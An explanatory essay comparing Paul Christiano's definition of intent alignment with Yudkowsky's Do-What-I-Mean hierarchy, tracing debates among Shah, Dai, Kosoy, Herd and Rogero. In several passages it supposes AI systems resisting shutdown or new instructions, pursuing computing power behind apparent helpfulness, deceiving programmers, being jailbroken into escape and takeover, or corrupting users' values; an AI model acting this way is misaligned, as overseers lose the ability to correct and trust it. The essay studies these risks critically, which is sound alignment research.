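# Paul Christiano's definition of intent alignment and the Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy

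## What Christiano's definition and Yudkowsky's hierarchy each say

In April 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, defined intent alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. He wrote that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The operator is the person or group the AI is there to serve, and the AI can be aligned even if it fails to do what they want. About two years earlier Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had drawn up the Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy, which ranks in six levels how far an AI uses a model of its user's wants and beliefs when it makes plans. Both deal with the gap between what a person tells a machine to do and what the person wants, but Christiano's definition concerns what the AI is trying to do, while Yudkowsky's hierarchy concerns how well it understands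 the person.

### The 2018 definition

Christiano wrote the definition to separate one problem from related problems. He uses "the alignment problem" to mean the problem of building powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators, which means getting an AI to try to do the right thing. Working out which thing is right is a separate problem, which an aligned AI would also work on, as a conscientious person would, but might fail to solve. Christiano acknowledges that other definitions cover much more. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he calls his own conception "slightly narrow" and explains that his 10% estimate of the risk leaves out most of what people normally worry about.

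Christiano's model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. If an AI stood in the same relation to H, he would count the alignment problem as solved. Such an assistant still makes mistakes, and Christiano lists four kinds. First, the assistant may misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about what H wants at that moment. Second, the assistant may know too little about the world to foresee a bad side effect. For example, an assistant tidying H's desk might not foresee that a draught will scatter the new piles. Third, the assistant may know too little about H's preferences to realise that a side effect is bad, and so might not know that H relied on the desk's old disorder. Fourth, the assistant may build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. This could produce a powerful system working against H, but Christiano still counts it as a mistake by an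 aligned assistant. Intent alignment therefore doesn't limit how much harm an aligned AI can do by accident.

All four are failures of knowledge or ability, and Christiano applies "aligned" only to motives. Teaching the assistant more about H makes it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Researchers call this the motivation-competence decomposition, which separates what a system is trying to do from how well it does it. But if an assistant cannot recognise H or communicate with H, it may make no sense to ask whether the two are aligned.

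An example clarifies what Christiano's definition means. A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on how we read "what H wants". On the *de re* ("about the thing") reading, the phrase refers to the particular thing H in fact wants, which is oranges, so A is not trying to do what H wants. On the *de dicto* ("about what is said") reading, A is trying to do what H wants, because A is aiming at "whatever H wants" under that description and has only guessed badly about how to do it. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so the apple-buyer is aligned. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction on Arbital, a wiki for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, whose index lists an entry of his on the difference between "give Alice the apple" and "give Alice what she wants".

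Christiano grants that the de re reading, or some broader definition, would also be defensible. He prefers the narrow definition because broader ones bring in many subproblems that he considers much less urgent and expects to need quite different techniques.

Under the de dicto reading, an AI that is trying to do what H wants will also try to handle its uncertainty as H would want, rather than guess carelessly. Whether it should ask "apples or oranges?" depends on how much the choice matters to H, how confident the AI is, and how annoying the question would be. It can also get this wrong, for instance by not realizing that H would have welcomed the question.

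Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise". He expects it to correspond to a sharper concept, but thinks this may not become clear until the field has made significant progress. The definition is imprecise partly because it uses the word "trying", and it is unclear how to apply notions like intention or motive to a machine. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to assume that a trained system is trying to achieve whatever objective its training optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, for example, but it would be wrong to say that a human has an incentive to maximise reproductive fitness. If he is right, nobody can infer a system's motives from its training objective alone, and the definition provides no other way to find them.

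Christiano thinks "what H wants" is even more of a problem. Someone has to settle what it means, including whether it refers to H's actual wants or an idealised version of them, and then put it in a form that can guide a machine. Christiano counts this work as part of the alignment problem and says it is necessary for building an AI that tries to do what H wants. This seems to conflict with his remark, at the end of the same post, that the field needs a term to separate his problem from others such as "understanding what humans want". The two statements are compatible if explaining what it is for H to want something is a different job from discovering that H wants oranges. But the difference is slight, and Christiano does not explain it in any detail.

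### Rival senses of "alignment"

Christiano narrowed the word "alignment", which others already used more broadly. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter was about "value alignment" but drew few citations. Current usage goes back to November 2014, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem". In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a contributor from MIRI recalls that drafts of the institute's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI deliberately left out "value" so that people would not mistake teaching an AI human values for the whole of alignment. The same contributor remembers Russell suggesting the term, although Russell later told another participant that he had not coined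 the name of the problem.

*AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses "alignment" to mean the entire research topic of developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. The metaphor is of pointing a rocket in a direction once it is built. In this sense, even the debate over how quickly an AI might gain capability is part of alignment theory. Some writers now call this broad sense "outcome alignment".

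Christiano first called his problem "the AI control problem", after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and switched to "alignment" when some people expressed concern about that name. The two terms differ slightly in scope. Control covers any way of coping with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's, including locking it in a secure box, whereas alignment means avoiding the difference. Christiano did not always use "alignment" in his narrow sense. *AI alignment topics*, his notice about research funding, used "AI alignment" for building systems that "robustly advance human interests", which is much closer to Yudkowsky's usage.

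The name "intent alignment" came soon after the 2018 post. Christiano used it in a 2019 talk at the EA Global conference, and his summary of the talk, *AI alignment landscape*, presents intent alignment as one part of "making AI go well". When the podcast host Daniel Filan asked him in 2021 what alignment was, Christiano repeated the 2018 definition almost word for word and offered "intent alignment" as the more specific term.

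### The Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy

"Do what I mean" is an old phrase in programming. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* opens with a memory of the Symbolics Lisp Machine. After a failed command, users could type "DWIM" and the computer would guess what they had been trying to do, which worked surprisingly often.

Yudkowsky used the phrase for Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, which Arbital's index credits to him. The hierarchy appears to date from the spring of 2016, because he last edited the entry it belongs to, *Safe plan identification and verification*, on 23 March 2016, and the related *Task identification problem* a day later. This fits *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, which places most of Arbital's writing on alignment between about 2015 and 2017.

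Yudkowsky defines Do-What-I-Mean as the ability of "an aligned AGI" to make better plans by using an explicit model of what the user wants or believes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of tasks that people can.) The hierarchy therefore assumes that the AGI already has good aims and ranks how well it understands its user, so it is not a guide to giving an AGI good aims. Yudkowsky wrote the entry about two years before Christiano's post, so "aligned" cannot refer to Christiano's definition.

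Yudkowsky describes the first four levels in terms of Task AGI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines this as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort. Bostrom calls such a system a genie, and its opposite is a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. A Task AGI can question its user before and during a job. Its designers may also have less to explain to it, because describing "cure cancer" well enough to rule out dead patients and other side effects is still difficult but might be simpler than describing everything that people value.

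The user still has to convey the order to the AGI, a problem Arbital calls safe plan identification. The user must communicate enough for the AGI to recognise outcomes in which the task is complete, and to find an acceptable way of reaching one without bad side effects. The user must then be able to confirm, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable. Yudkowsky treats corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction, including changes to itself and shutdown, as a separate problem. The practical reason for moving up the hierarchy is to save the time people spend checking plans, since an AGI that understands its user better will propose fewer plans that the user has to reject.

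The lowest level is *no understanding of human intentions*. The AGI knows only the task its user has communicated, and the user has to vet every potential impact separately. Asked to cure cancer, it may offer a plan that removes the cancer but kills the patient, because it does not start out knowing that anyone would object.

Yudkowsky calls the next level *Do What You Don't Know I Dislike*. (In these names "I" is the user and "you" is the AGI.) At this level the AGI has background knowledge of some human goals and of which parts of the world people consider important. For example, it has a general notion of human health and expects users to prefer plans that leave the patient well, so its plan for removing the cancer already includes sealing any blood vessels the operation cuts. It therefore needs fewer rounds of questions and answers to reach a plan people will accept.

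At *Do What You Know I Understood* the AGI also models what people believe. It compares what the humans expect a plan to do with what it expects itself, and reports any difference. Yudkowsky gives no cancer example for this level, but suppose the doctors approve a drug believing it will spare the patient's fertility, while the AGI predicts that it will not. The AGI tells them so before anyone acts. It does not need to know whether the doctors would mind, only that they expect the plan to do something it will not do.

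*Do What I Know I Mean*, or DWIKIM, requires a psychological model of human preference. A list of things that matter to people is no longer enough, because the AGI must predict how users behave and learn from this what they want. Yudkowsky imagines an AGI that reads a lot of online writing, builds a model of human psychology from it, and guesses that the user wants a cancer cure for altruistic reasons, to make the patient healthier. The user already knows this, but the AGI has worked it out without being told.

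Under *Do What I Don't Know I Mean*, or DWIDKIM, the AGI considers more than what the user currently thinks. It does some basic extrapolation from its model of the user and notices when learning another fact might change the user's mind. For example, a patient might ask for the removal of a tumour without knowing that it is growing too slowly ever to cause harm, and the AGI might predict that the patient would drop the request on learning this. Yudkowsky advises that, unless people trust this model of the user a great deal, the AGI should warn the user rather than act on its guess about what the user would have said.

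The top level is *extrapolated volition*, or *coherent extrapolated volition* when it combines everyone's volitions. The AGI does what it thinks the user, or all of humanity, would have told it to do if they were as intelligent as the AGI, knew more, could consider more arguments and reflected better on themselves. An example on Arbital is whether you should bring lemonade if someone asks you for orange juice and you know there is none in the refrigerator. Yudkowsky proposes coherent extrapolated volition as a target for an autonomous superintelligence, not for an AGI that carries out a user's orders.

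The last step therefore changes the user's role as well as the quality of the AGI's model. At DWIDKIM, if the AGI follows Yudkowsky's advice, the user still gives the orders and hears the warnings, whereas under extrapolated volition the AGI acts on an order that nobody has actually given. Yudkowsky warns, among other things, that at the higher levels users may stop checking an AGI that is almost always right. Seth Herd's later *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) argues for an AGI whose central goal is both to follow instructions as the user meant them and to check before it does anything consequential, which Herd calls "do what I mean and check" (DWIMAC).

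Yudkowsky and Christiano had disagreed, in comments on Arbital's entry about Task AGI, over how little a genie could know about its user. Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without being good at predicting the person who gave them, and thought that a genie which consulted humans on every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. Yudkowsky thought that some parts of what humans want are much easier to teach than others. He argued that a cautious genie with a general habit of avoiding unnecessary effects could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano replied that errors in predicting people need not be catastrophic, provided that the AI correctly understands human values to be the things that humans want. He built his 2018 definition on recognisably the same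 de dicto idea.

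## How the definition maps onto the levels of the hierarchy

An AI can satisfy Christiano's definition and still rank low on Yudkowsky's hierarchy, or the other way round. Suppose a doctor asks an AI to cure a patient's cancer. The AI wants only to do what the doctor wants, but it knows very little about people and proposes an operation that would remove the tumour and kill the patient. When the doctor objects, it drops the plan and looks for another. Christiano would count this AI as aligned, because the bad plan came from ignorance, but it belongs near the bottom of the hierarchy.

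Now suppose the doctor gives the same request to an AI with an excellent psychological model of the doctor. It knows that the doctor wants the patient to live, which side effects the doctor would overlook, and how to word a plan so that the doctor approves it. But it is trying to get more computing power, and it works on the cure only because success will bring it some. This AI is not aligned in Christiano's sense, even if the patient recovers. Its model of the doctor would be good enough for DWIDKIM, the level at which an AGI notices that a further fact might change the user's mind, so anyone who used the hierarchy as a scale of alignment would rank it above the well-meaning AI. But this AI has no place in the hierarchy, because Yudkowsky ranks only AGIs that are already aligned.

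### Where motive and understanding meet

The separation is less clean at the bottom of the hierarchy. An AI that is trying de dicto to do what H wants must represent H as wanting things. Yudkowsky's lowest level is an AGI with no understanding of human intentions. If this means that the AGI has no notion of wanting, it can aim for there to be no tumour but not to do what the doctor wants, and Christiano's definition doesn't apply to it. Neither man draws this inference. Christiano comes closest when he mentions an assistant too limited to recognise or communicate with H, but an AGI at the lowest level can communicate, since it can take an order and answer questions about its plans.

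The definition probably requires an AI to understand only a little about what its user wants, though. An AI could grasp that the doctor wants something while knowing nothing about it beyond the words "cure cancer", and it would then have good reason to ask many questions. One level up, at Do What You Don't Know I Dislike, the AGI expects users to prefer some plans to others, which seems to be enough understanding for the definition.

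A large enough mistake about H's wants can also look like a different motive. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, raised this in the comments on Christiano's post, using the example of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from how they behave. If the method rests on wrong assumptions about human behaviour, the AI may infer something that has nothing to do with the person's wants. Kosoy asked how to distinguish being wrong about what the user wants from pursuing something unrelated. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who defended Christiano's definition, answered that the AI she described would not be intent-aligned, but granted that the boundary was fuzzy. The de dicto reading suggests one test, which is how the AI responds to correction. Christiano's apple-buyer would switch to oranges on learning that H prefers them. An AI that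 keeps pursuing a mistaken list of H's wants after H objects is no longer trying to do what H wants.

At the top of the hierarchy, better understanding of the user may make a good motive harder to instil. Yudkowsky warns on Arbital that if an AGI bases its plans on its model of the user, and people do not fully supervise those plans, the model becomes part of a very complicated goal that would be harder to train and more likely to break. He thinks the danger may be smaller if the AGI uses the model only to flag problems in plans it produced another way. Christiano's aim looks simpler, since "do what H wants" is a short description that leaves the details for the AI to learn. But once the AI bases its plans on its model of H, any error in the model also affects what the AI pursues.

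Yudkowsky also gives several other warnings about the higher levels. An accurate model of human psychology would make it easier for an AGI to deceive its programmers if something else went wrong. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be conscious and capable of suffering, a possibility that Arbital calls "mindcrime". An AGI that works out what a much wiser version of the user would want, and then asks the real user about it, might expose the user to something harmful. In Yudkowsky's example, it proposes that the user stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes because this might change the user's mind about some things. Even a perfectly safe genie might be bad for the character of programmers who get every wish immediately and without effort.

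Yudkowsky fears that people will stop checking an AGI's plans when it correctly guesses what they meant 99% of the time, though they ought to wait for 99.999999%, or one mistake in every hundred million requests. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* explains why a more reliable machine can be more dangerous. If a robotic car makes the right decision 99% of the time, the driver has to grab the wheel every day and so stays alert. At 99.99%, the driver has to step in on only one day in a hundred, gets out of practice, and crashes after a couple of months.

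Deception requires an AI whose motive has already gone wrong, but an AI that is trying its hardest to do what H wants can still make H complacent enough to skip the check that would have caught an honest mistake. Intent alignment therefore doesn't protect against complacency, and the danger grows as the AI's model of H improves, until the model is almost perfect.

### Which wants the definition refers to

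Christiano's definition does not specify how much "what H wants" includes beyond what H asks for. In an online discussion of the term "intent alignment", participants distinguished four things an AI might do: intend what H wants, achieve what H wants, intend H's true goals, or achieve H's true goals. The table applies these distinctions to a patient, H, who asks an AI to remove a tumour that H does not know is harmless.

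| | What H wants the AI to do | H's true goals |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI intends it** | The AI tries to remove the tumour. | The AI tries to give H a long and healthy life. |
| **The AI achieves it** | The tumour is gone. | H has a long and healthy life. |

One participant took Christiano's "intent alignment" to mean intending to do what H wants, and "outcome alignment" to mean achieving H's true goals. This left no name for an AI that intends to pursue H's true goals, and the participant thought it needed one. Another participant saw no need for the right-hand column, because if H wants the AI to work out H's true goals, an AI that pursues them is doing what H wants.

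Moving up the hierarchy changes the AGI's position in this grid in two ways. Up to DWIKIM, where the AGI has a psychological model of what the user prefers, better understanding mostly helps it achieve what it already intends. From DWIDKIM upwards, better understanding also shifts its focus from H's request to H's true goals.

Christiano's answer largely merges the two columns. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his approach, objected in the comments on the 2018 post that H might be wrong about H's own values and want the AI to do something harmful. The AI would then be aligned by Christiano's definition without pursuing a beneficial goal. Christiano replied that by "want" he meant an idealised want that is hard to define, and that putting "truly" or "normatively" before it only added emphasis. Dai answered that most people use "want" and "values" for whatever a person currently believes they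 want, so readers would keep misunderstanding Christiano.

Christiano also defended his usage as ordinary English. If someone tries to help you get what you want, but fails to tell you about a consideration that would completely change your view of what you want, we would normally say that the helper made a mistake. This example fits DWIDKIM almost exactly but falls short of extrapolated volition.

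In another exchange Christiano went further up the hierarchy, writing that by "preference" he usually means a person's preference after idealised reflection. He thinks that what he would say after such reflection is the best way we can hope to find of capturing what he actually wants, but he does not define his actual wants that way. A particular process of reflection might, for example, make him selfish, with values opposed to his current ones. He also distinguished how much reflection a want has been through from how far into the future it reaches. The AI he had in mind would serve short-term wants, such as staying informed and in control, but would interpret them as H would after reflection.

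Dai pointed out that an AI that serves H's reflective preferences would resist being switched off by H if it believed that H, on reflection, would prefer it to keep running. If it has misjudged H, there may be no way to stop it. Christiano agreed that, as a safeguard against errors, we might want an AI to accept correction in all cases, even where we would not prefer this on reflection. So on his reading intent alignment doesn't guarantee corrigibility, and designers may have to add it.

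Seth Herd's reading stays much closer to the request. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd proposes "do what I mean and check" (DWIMAC) as the target. Under DWIMAC, the AGI learns what people tend to mean by their words and carries out instructions in that sense, rather than learning what the user wants and pursuing that. Herd doesn't want it to have the goal of being helpful, because it would then have to decide for itself what counts as help.

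Herd takes a good employee as the model. When asked to prepare reports for the first time, the employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when the work will be done. If told to increase sales of one product, they avoid a strategy that would reduce sales of another. Even if they are quite sure that the boss, deep down, wants a holiday, they do not arrange a month's cover without asking.

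Such an employee needs a good deal of understanding. Repeating a plan back resembles the level at which the AGI reports where its expectations differ from people's. Seeing that the boss wants a holiday takes the psychological model of DWIKIM or even DWIDKIM. DWIMAC differs from extrapolated volition in that the AGI does not act on its deeper guesses, however good, until the user agrees.

It is still unclear which instruction an AGI should prioritize. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd notes that an AGI whose goal is to carry out the last instruction it received has a reason to resist new ones, because a change of goal would keep it from finishing. An AGI that cares most about following the next instruction has a reason to resist being shut down, because it could not follow any instructions after that. Herd suggests giving the AGI three standing orders,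 ranked by priority: to shut down if told to, to stay open to new instructions, and to carry out the last instruction. He admits that this feels like a clumsy hack.

*Do what we mean vs. do what we say* (Shah, 2018) describes a way to combine the two approaches. The core of the AI would do what people mean, while a separate part would do what they say as an extra layer of safety. If someone ordered the AI to shut down, it would do so even if the core were certain the order was a mistake.

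### When to ask and when to warn

Both Christiano and Yudkowsky expect an AI to consult people, but they leave the decision to different parties. Christiano leaves it to the AI to weigh the risk of guessing against the annoyance of asking. He gives no formula, but a simple version would be for the AI to ask whenever

(1 − p) × L > c,

where p is the AI's confidence that it has guessed H's wants correctly, L is the loss to H if it has guessed wrongly, and c is the cost to H of being interrupted. If L is 1,000 and c is 5, an AI that is 99% confident expects to lose 10 by guessing and should ask. At 99.9% it expects to lose only 1 and should go ahead.

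Yudkowsky's advice to warn the user at DWIDKIM depends instead on how much people trust the AGI's model of the user, and they may trust it much less than the AGI does. Suppose an AI looking after a patient overnight is 99.9% sure that the doctor would change a drug dose on seeing a new test result. By the formula, with the figures above, it should change the dose and let the doctor sleep. On Yudkowsky's advice, it should wake the doctor unless people have already found good reason to rely on its judgement. Herd's employee also acts as Yudkowsky advises, asking about the holiday even when quite certain of the answer.

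The weakness of Christiano's rule is that the AI uses its own estimate of p. If it is right only 99% of the time but believes it is right 99.9% of the time, it will stay silent in cases where it should ask. Christiano allows for mistakes of this kind and would still call the AI aligned. But a fixed habit of warning also has a drawback. If the AI wakes a doctor every night to approve changes that always turn out to be right, the doctor may start approving them without checking them properly.

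### Whether intent alignment collapses into extrapolated volition

In *Intent alignment seems incoherent* (LessWrong, 7 October 2025), Joe Rogero argues that there is no stable stopping point between following instructions and extrapolated volition. People and institutions have no single, consistent intent for an AI to be aligned with, so the AI has to construct one. Every instruction in ordinary language is ambiguous, and the AI must either resolve the ambiguity itself or ask. If it asks, the answer is also in ordinary language and brings new ambiguities, so at some point the AI must decide for itself that it has understood enough.

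Instructions also conflict. A developer who asks for a summary that leaves out nothing important wants both brevity and completeness, and the AI must predict which the developer would give up. Rogero adds that an adequate AI would have to tell what its developers want in the moment from what they would endorse on reflection, and refuse requests that would turn out horribly by the developers' own values. An AI that did all this well enough would in effect be carrying out its developers' extrapolated volition. An AI that fell short would eventually do something its developers did not want, and Rogero expects this to happen by the time AI is better at alignment research than the best humans. Rogero presents the argument as a confusion that somebody might clear up.

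Herd replied the next day, agreeing that aligning an AI with people's long-term intent is more or less incoherent because they have few long-term intentions. But Herd uses "intent alignment" to mean alignment with a particular person's short-term intent, which amounts to following instructions as that person meant them. This seemed coherent to Herd, though not free of problems.

Rogero answered that the same difficulty arises in the short term, such as when a programmer hijacks the channel through which instructions arrive. An AI that obeys the hijacker either cannot recognise an intruder or does not care what its real developers intend. One that ignores the hijacker must have another way of working out what the developers intend, which people will find harder to inspect. Rogero thinks that an AI robust enough to cope with this would be hard to tell apart from one that was also aligned for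 the long term, or at least one with a dangerously good understanding of the world. Herd had already listed related problems, such as how an AGI should verify its user's identity and what it should do when members of a group give conflicting orders, but had no good solutions to them.

The hijacking case shows that the AI needs to know who H is and whether a message really comes from H, but not that it needs to know what H would want after long reflection. Similarly, a bank clerk can refuse a forged cheque without having a view on whether the customer spends money wisely.

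Ambiguity is the harder problem for Herd. In the comments on *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, one reader argued that an AI that perfectly understood what its user's values implied, and acted on them, would in practice share those values. Another objected that a person can be interpreted in more than one way. Someone who keeps trying and failing to quit smoking may really want to stop, or may really want to smoke, and the AI can't satisfy both interpretations however well it understands the person. The readers also considered how much initiative the AI should take. If asked for coffee, it might fetch a cup, or it might rearrange the user's life so that the user slept better and no longer wanted any. Herd accepted that instruction-following and full alignment with a person's values lie on a continuum, but thought that instruction-following tolerates errors better,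 since the user can always explain more and the AI can always ask.

Rogero is probably right that an AI cannot interpret instructions well without a model of the person that reaches some way up the hierarchy. But having such a model doesn't determine how the AI uses it. At DWIDKIM, a patient who hears that the tumour is harmless and still wants it removed will get the operation, whereas the AI Rogero considers adequate might have to refuse. Rogero's argument doesn't rule out Herd's target if a person's decision can remain final even when the AI predicts that the person will regret it. But the AI will then sometimes carry out an order that its user, on reflection, would not have wanted it to obey.

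## The case that intent alignment is a narrower and more tractable goal

Rohin Shah made an influential case for Christiano's definition in a comment on the 2018 post. He described two ways to divide the task of building AI systems that do what people want. The first, which he called the definition-optimization decomposition, is to define the behaviour we want from an AI and then work out how to obtain it. The second, the motivation-competence decomposition, is based on Christiano's split between an AI's motives and its ability.

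Suppose researchers want an AI that treats cancer patients. They could write a function that scores every possible outcome of treatment and build a machine that seeks high scores. If the function leaves out fertility, the machine has no reason to protect it, and a more powerful machine will find more ways to sacrifice it for a slightly better score. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. Or they could build an AI that tries to help the patient. It may overlook fertility too, but it will try to learn about the mistake and fix it.

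Shah preferred the second approach mainly because it isolates the urgent difficulty. An AI that is trying to do what we want can still go wrong, but he thought it much less likely to cause human extinction. He also expected safety to fail more gradually. Incompetence would mostly cause small problems, and an AI with a slightly wrong motive might help people correct that motive. Researchers call this a "basin of attraction", because a motive that starts close enough to the right one tends to move towards it. Shah was optimistic about this, but said a lot depends on what "slightly" means.

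He also found it easier to imagine solving the motivation problem. He could picture a person honestly trying to help him, but not one who knew how to derive the best possible behaviour for his goals. Researchers had worked on the definition-optimization approach for quite some time, modelling AIs as maximisers of expected utility, and had found many negative results and few positive ones.

Shah admitted that his preferred approach was informal and that, because so few people had tried it, there might be no progress to make. He also expected many researchers to object that any sufficiently intelligent AI will behave like a utility maximiser anyway, which would bring back the old problems. He did not find this objection convincing and later wrote a longer reply.

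### Assistance games

Shah later gave another argument, which links the informal definition to existing mathematics. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI both try to score well on the person's reward function, but only the person knows the function. The AI assigns a probability to each function the person might have, and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

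Take Christiano's apples and oranges. The AI starts out thinking it equally likely that H prefers either fruit. It assumes that someone who prefers oranges will pick an orange 80% of the time, and that someone who prefers apples will pick one 20% of the time. When H picks an orange, the probability that H prefers oranges rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

After a second orange it rises to about 94%. A better estimate helps the AI score better, so it has a reason to watch H and ask questions even if nobody programs it to be curious about H.

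Shah described intent alignment as a generalisation of this setup. An AI trying to help H should also try to find out what H cares about. He hoped researchers could get this behaviour without the assumptions assistance games need, such as H having a fixed reward function and knowing what it is. The 80% and 20% in the example are also assumptions. If H picks oranges only because they are nearer, the AI will grow increasingly confident in a false belief.

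### The coin example

Shah made the argument about tractability in an exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, who wants mathematical guarantees of safety. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin 21 times and you must say whether there were more heads or more tails. You can't see the flips, but you can try to build a machine that reports them. Machine A is easy to build and has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. Machine B never makes a mistake, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time.

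Machine A misreports at least one flip about 19% of the time, but this seldom changes the answer. The flips split 11 to 10 in about 34% of cases, and in those cases A names the wrong side a little under 10% of the time. Wider splits need two or more unlucky errors and add very little. Overall, A gives the right answer about 97% of the time. If you try to build B and guess when it isn't ready, you are right

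0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

of the time. B would need about a 93% chance of being ready before it was the better choice.

Shah used the example to show why someone might choose a riskier option that is easier to build, and said it was not a proper model of intent alignment. The figures are invented, and nobody knows whether an intent-aligned AI would have an error rate closer to 1% or 40%. The example also assumes that errors are random. If an enemy could see the flips and choose just one for A to misreport, it could reverse the answer whenever the split was 11 to 10. A would then be right only 66% of the time, and B would be the better choice. Much of Shah's disagreement with Kosoy is about whether an AI's mistakes would be more like random errors or errors chosen by an enemy.

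### Herd's comparison with value alignment

Shah compared work on motives with other AI safety work. Seth Herd instead compares an AGI that follows instructions with one that acts on human values without waiting for orders. Herd treats instruction-following as one form of Christiano's intent alignment, so his argument doesn't cover every AI that Christiano would call aligned, and it has little bearing on one that serves an idealised version of what H wants.

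In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd argues that nobody is close to knowing what an independent AGI should do far into the future, or how to specify it precisely enough. People who build an instruction-following AGI can ask for obvious improvements, such as cures for diseases, while they take their time deciding what they want in the long run.

People can also correct an instruction-following AGI as they go. Herd estimated in 2024 that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. That would be a poor basis for handing over the future, but it might be enough if people keep asking the AGI how it would interpret various commands, and shut it down and re-engineer it when they dislike the answers. In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* (2024), Herd argues that instruction-following has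 a stronger basin of attraction than value alignment, because people can tell the AGI to stop, or to explain its motives so that they can decide whether to change them. He accepts that an AGI with roughly human values might also improve its understanding of those values over time.

The argument depends on the AGI being at least somewhat honest, and Herd concedes that it fails if the AGI is deceptive at its core. It also depends on how quickly AGI improves. Herd expects months or years between near-human and superhuman AGI, and says the risks might rule the scheme out if progress were much faster.

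*AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly distinguishes "aimability", getting an AI to do what its owner intends, from "goalcraft", choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. It calls aimability a relatively well-defined technical problem and holds that almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability. But aimability requires the AI to do what its owner intends, whereas Christiano's definition requires only that it try.

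By 2025, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd considered instruction-following harder than he had thought, "but still probably easier than full value alignment." He worried that an AGI would guard its current task, and he also worried about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. If an AGI were as easy to jailbreak as the models of 2025, any user could order it to escape and take over, and training that stressed obedience would make it more likely to comply. One reader objected that an AGI able to do research and outplay clever adversaries would not share the flaws of current models. Herd agreed that jailbreaking might stop being a problem, but thought it might persist if the AGI still had a language model at its core.

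Developers train models to refuse harmful requests as well as to follow instructions. Herd expects future systems to remember their own conclusions about how such goals fit together, so it is hard to predict which goal would take priority. This problem may also affect value alignment, which may be one reason he kept his ranking of the two targets.

### Wei Dai on urgency and the oracle

Wei Dai liked Shah's decomposition as a way to break up a large problem, but disagreed that all the urgent work falls under motivation. Dai considered it crucial to help people understand their own values and to defend those values against manipulation by other AIs, and the decomposition puts both problems under competence. Even a well-meaning AI might corrupt people's values, for example by giving them power faster than they could mature morally, or by producing, at their request, moral arguments that were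 wrong but extremely persuasive.

Christiano wrote in his original post that broader definitions bring in less urgent problems. He later said he shouldn't have written this, because it is bad to use a definition to settle which research should come first. He also said it was not obvious that alignment mattered more than the problems Dai had raised. He still wanted alignment to have its own name, so that people could compare the problems and try to solve each one separately.

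Shah's reason was that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help us understand our values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until we do. Dai replied that although realising this is easy, helping is much harder. An AI also can't tell which actions are irreversible in the sense that matters without knowing something about what is valuable. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think that all resources should go towards stopping humanity from colonising space, and would then count using them for anything else as an irreversible loss.

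Alex Turner, who was developing a way to limit AI side effects, disagreed with Dai on this point. His method penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve various other goals, and he reported unpublished experiments in which it worked even when he chose those goals at random. This might stop an AI from wrecking a city by accident, but it is less clear that it would stop one from persuading people of a bad moral theory.

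Shah was less hopeful about defending people against manipulation, since that probably takes a very competent AI and people need protection before AI improves that much. He hoped people would agree to hold back technologies that might corrupt them. Dai asked why people couldn't also agree to delay AI until someone had solved motivation, in which case motivation wouldn't be urgent either. Shah answered that it is easier to agree on limits for a future technology than to stop something already under way. His case for putting motivation first rests partly on this guess about politics.

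Dai also argued that researchers can't cleanly separate motivation from competence. Suppose they solve the motivation problem by building a perfect imitation of a person who sincerely wants to help H. To make it more competent, they give it an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and while working out the answer, the oracle starts to pursue something harmful and destroys the world. Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation or competence.

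Shah first called it a failure of competence, because the imitation never wanted the world destroyed. When Dai pointed out that the combined system was no longer trying to do what H wanted, Shah replied that the combination had no single motive, so his framework didn't really apply to it. Dai asked whether the framework also failed for Christiano's proposals, which combine many agents too. Christiano said that it can apply to such systems, and that the human and oracle together are unaligned in situations where the human would ask such questions. Shah came to roughly agree.

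Under Christiano's answer, a system can be aligned in one situation and unaligned in another. Researchers therefore can't solve motivation once and then add competence, because each addition may create situations in which the system is unaligned. Shah accepted that the lack of a clean separation between motivation and competence was a drawback, but still hoped to solve motivation first and leave most of the competence problem for later.

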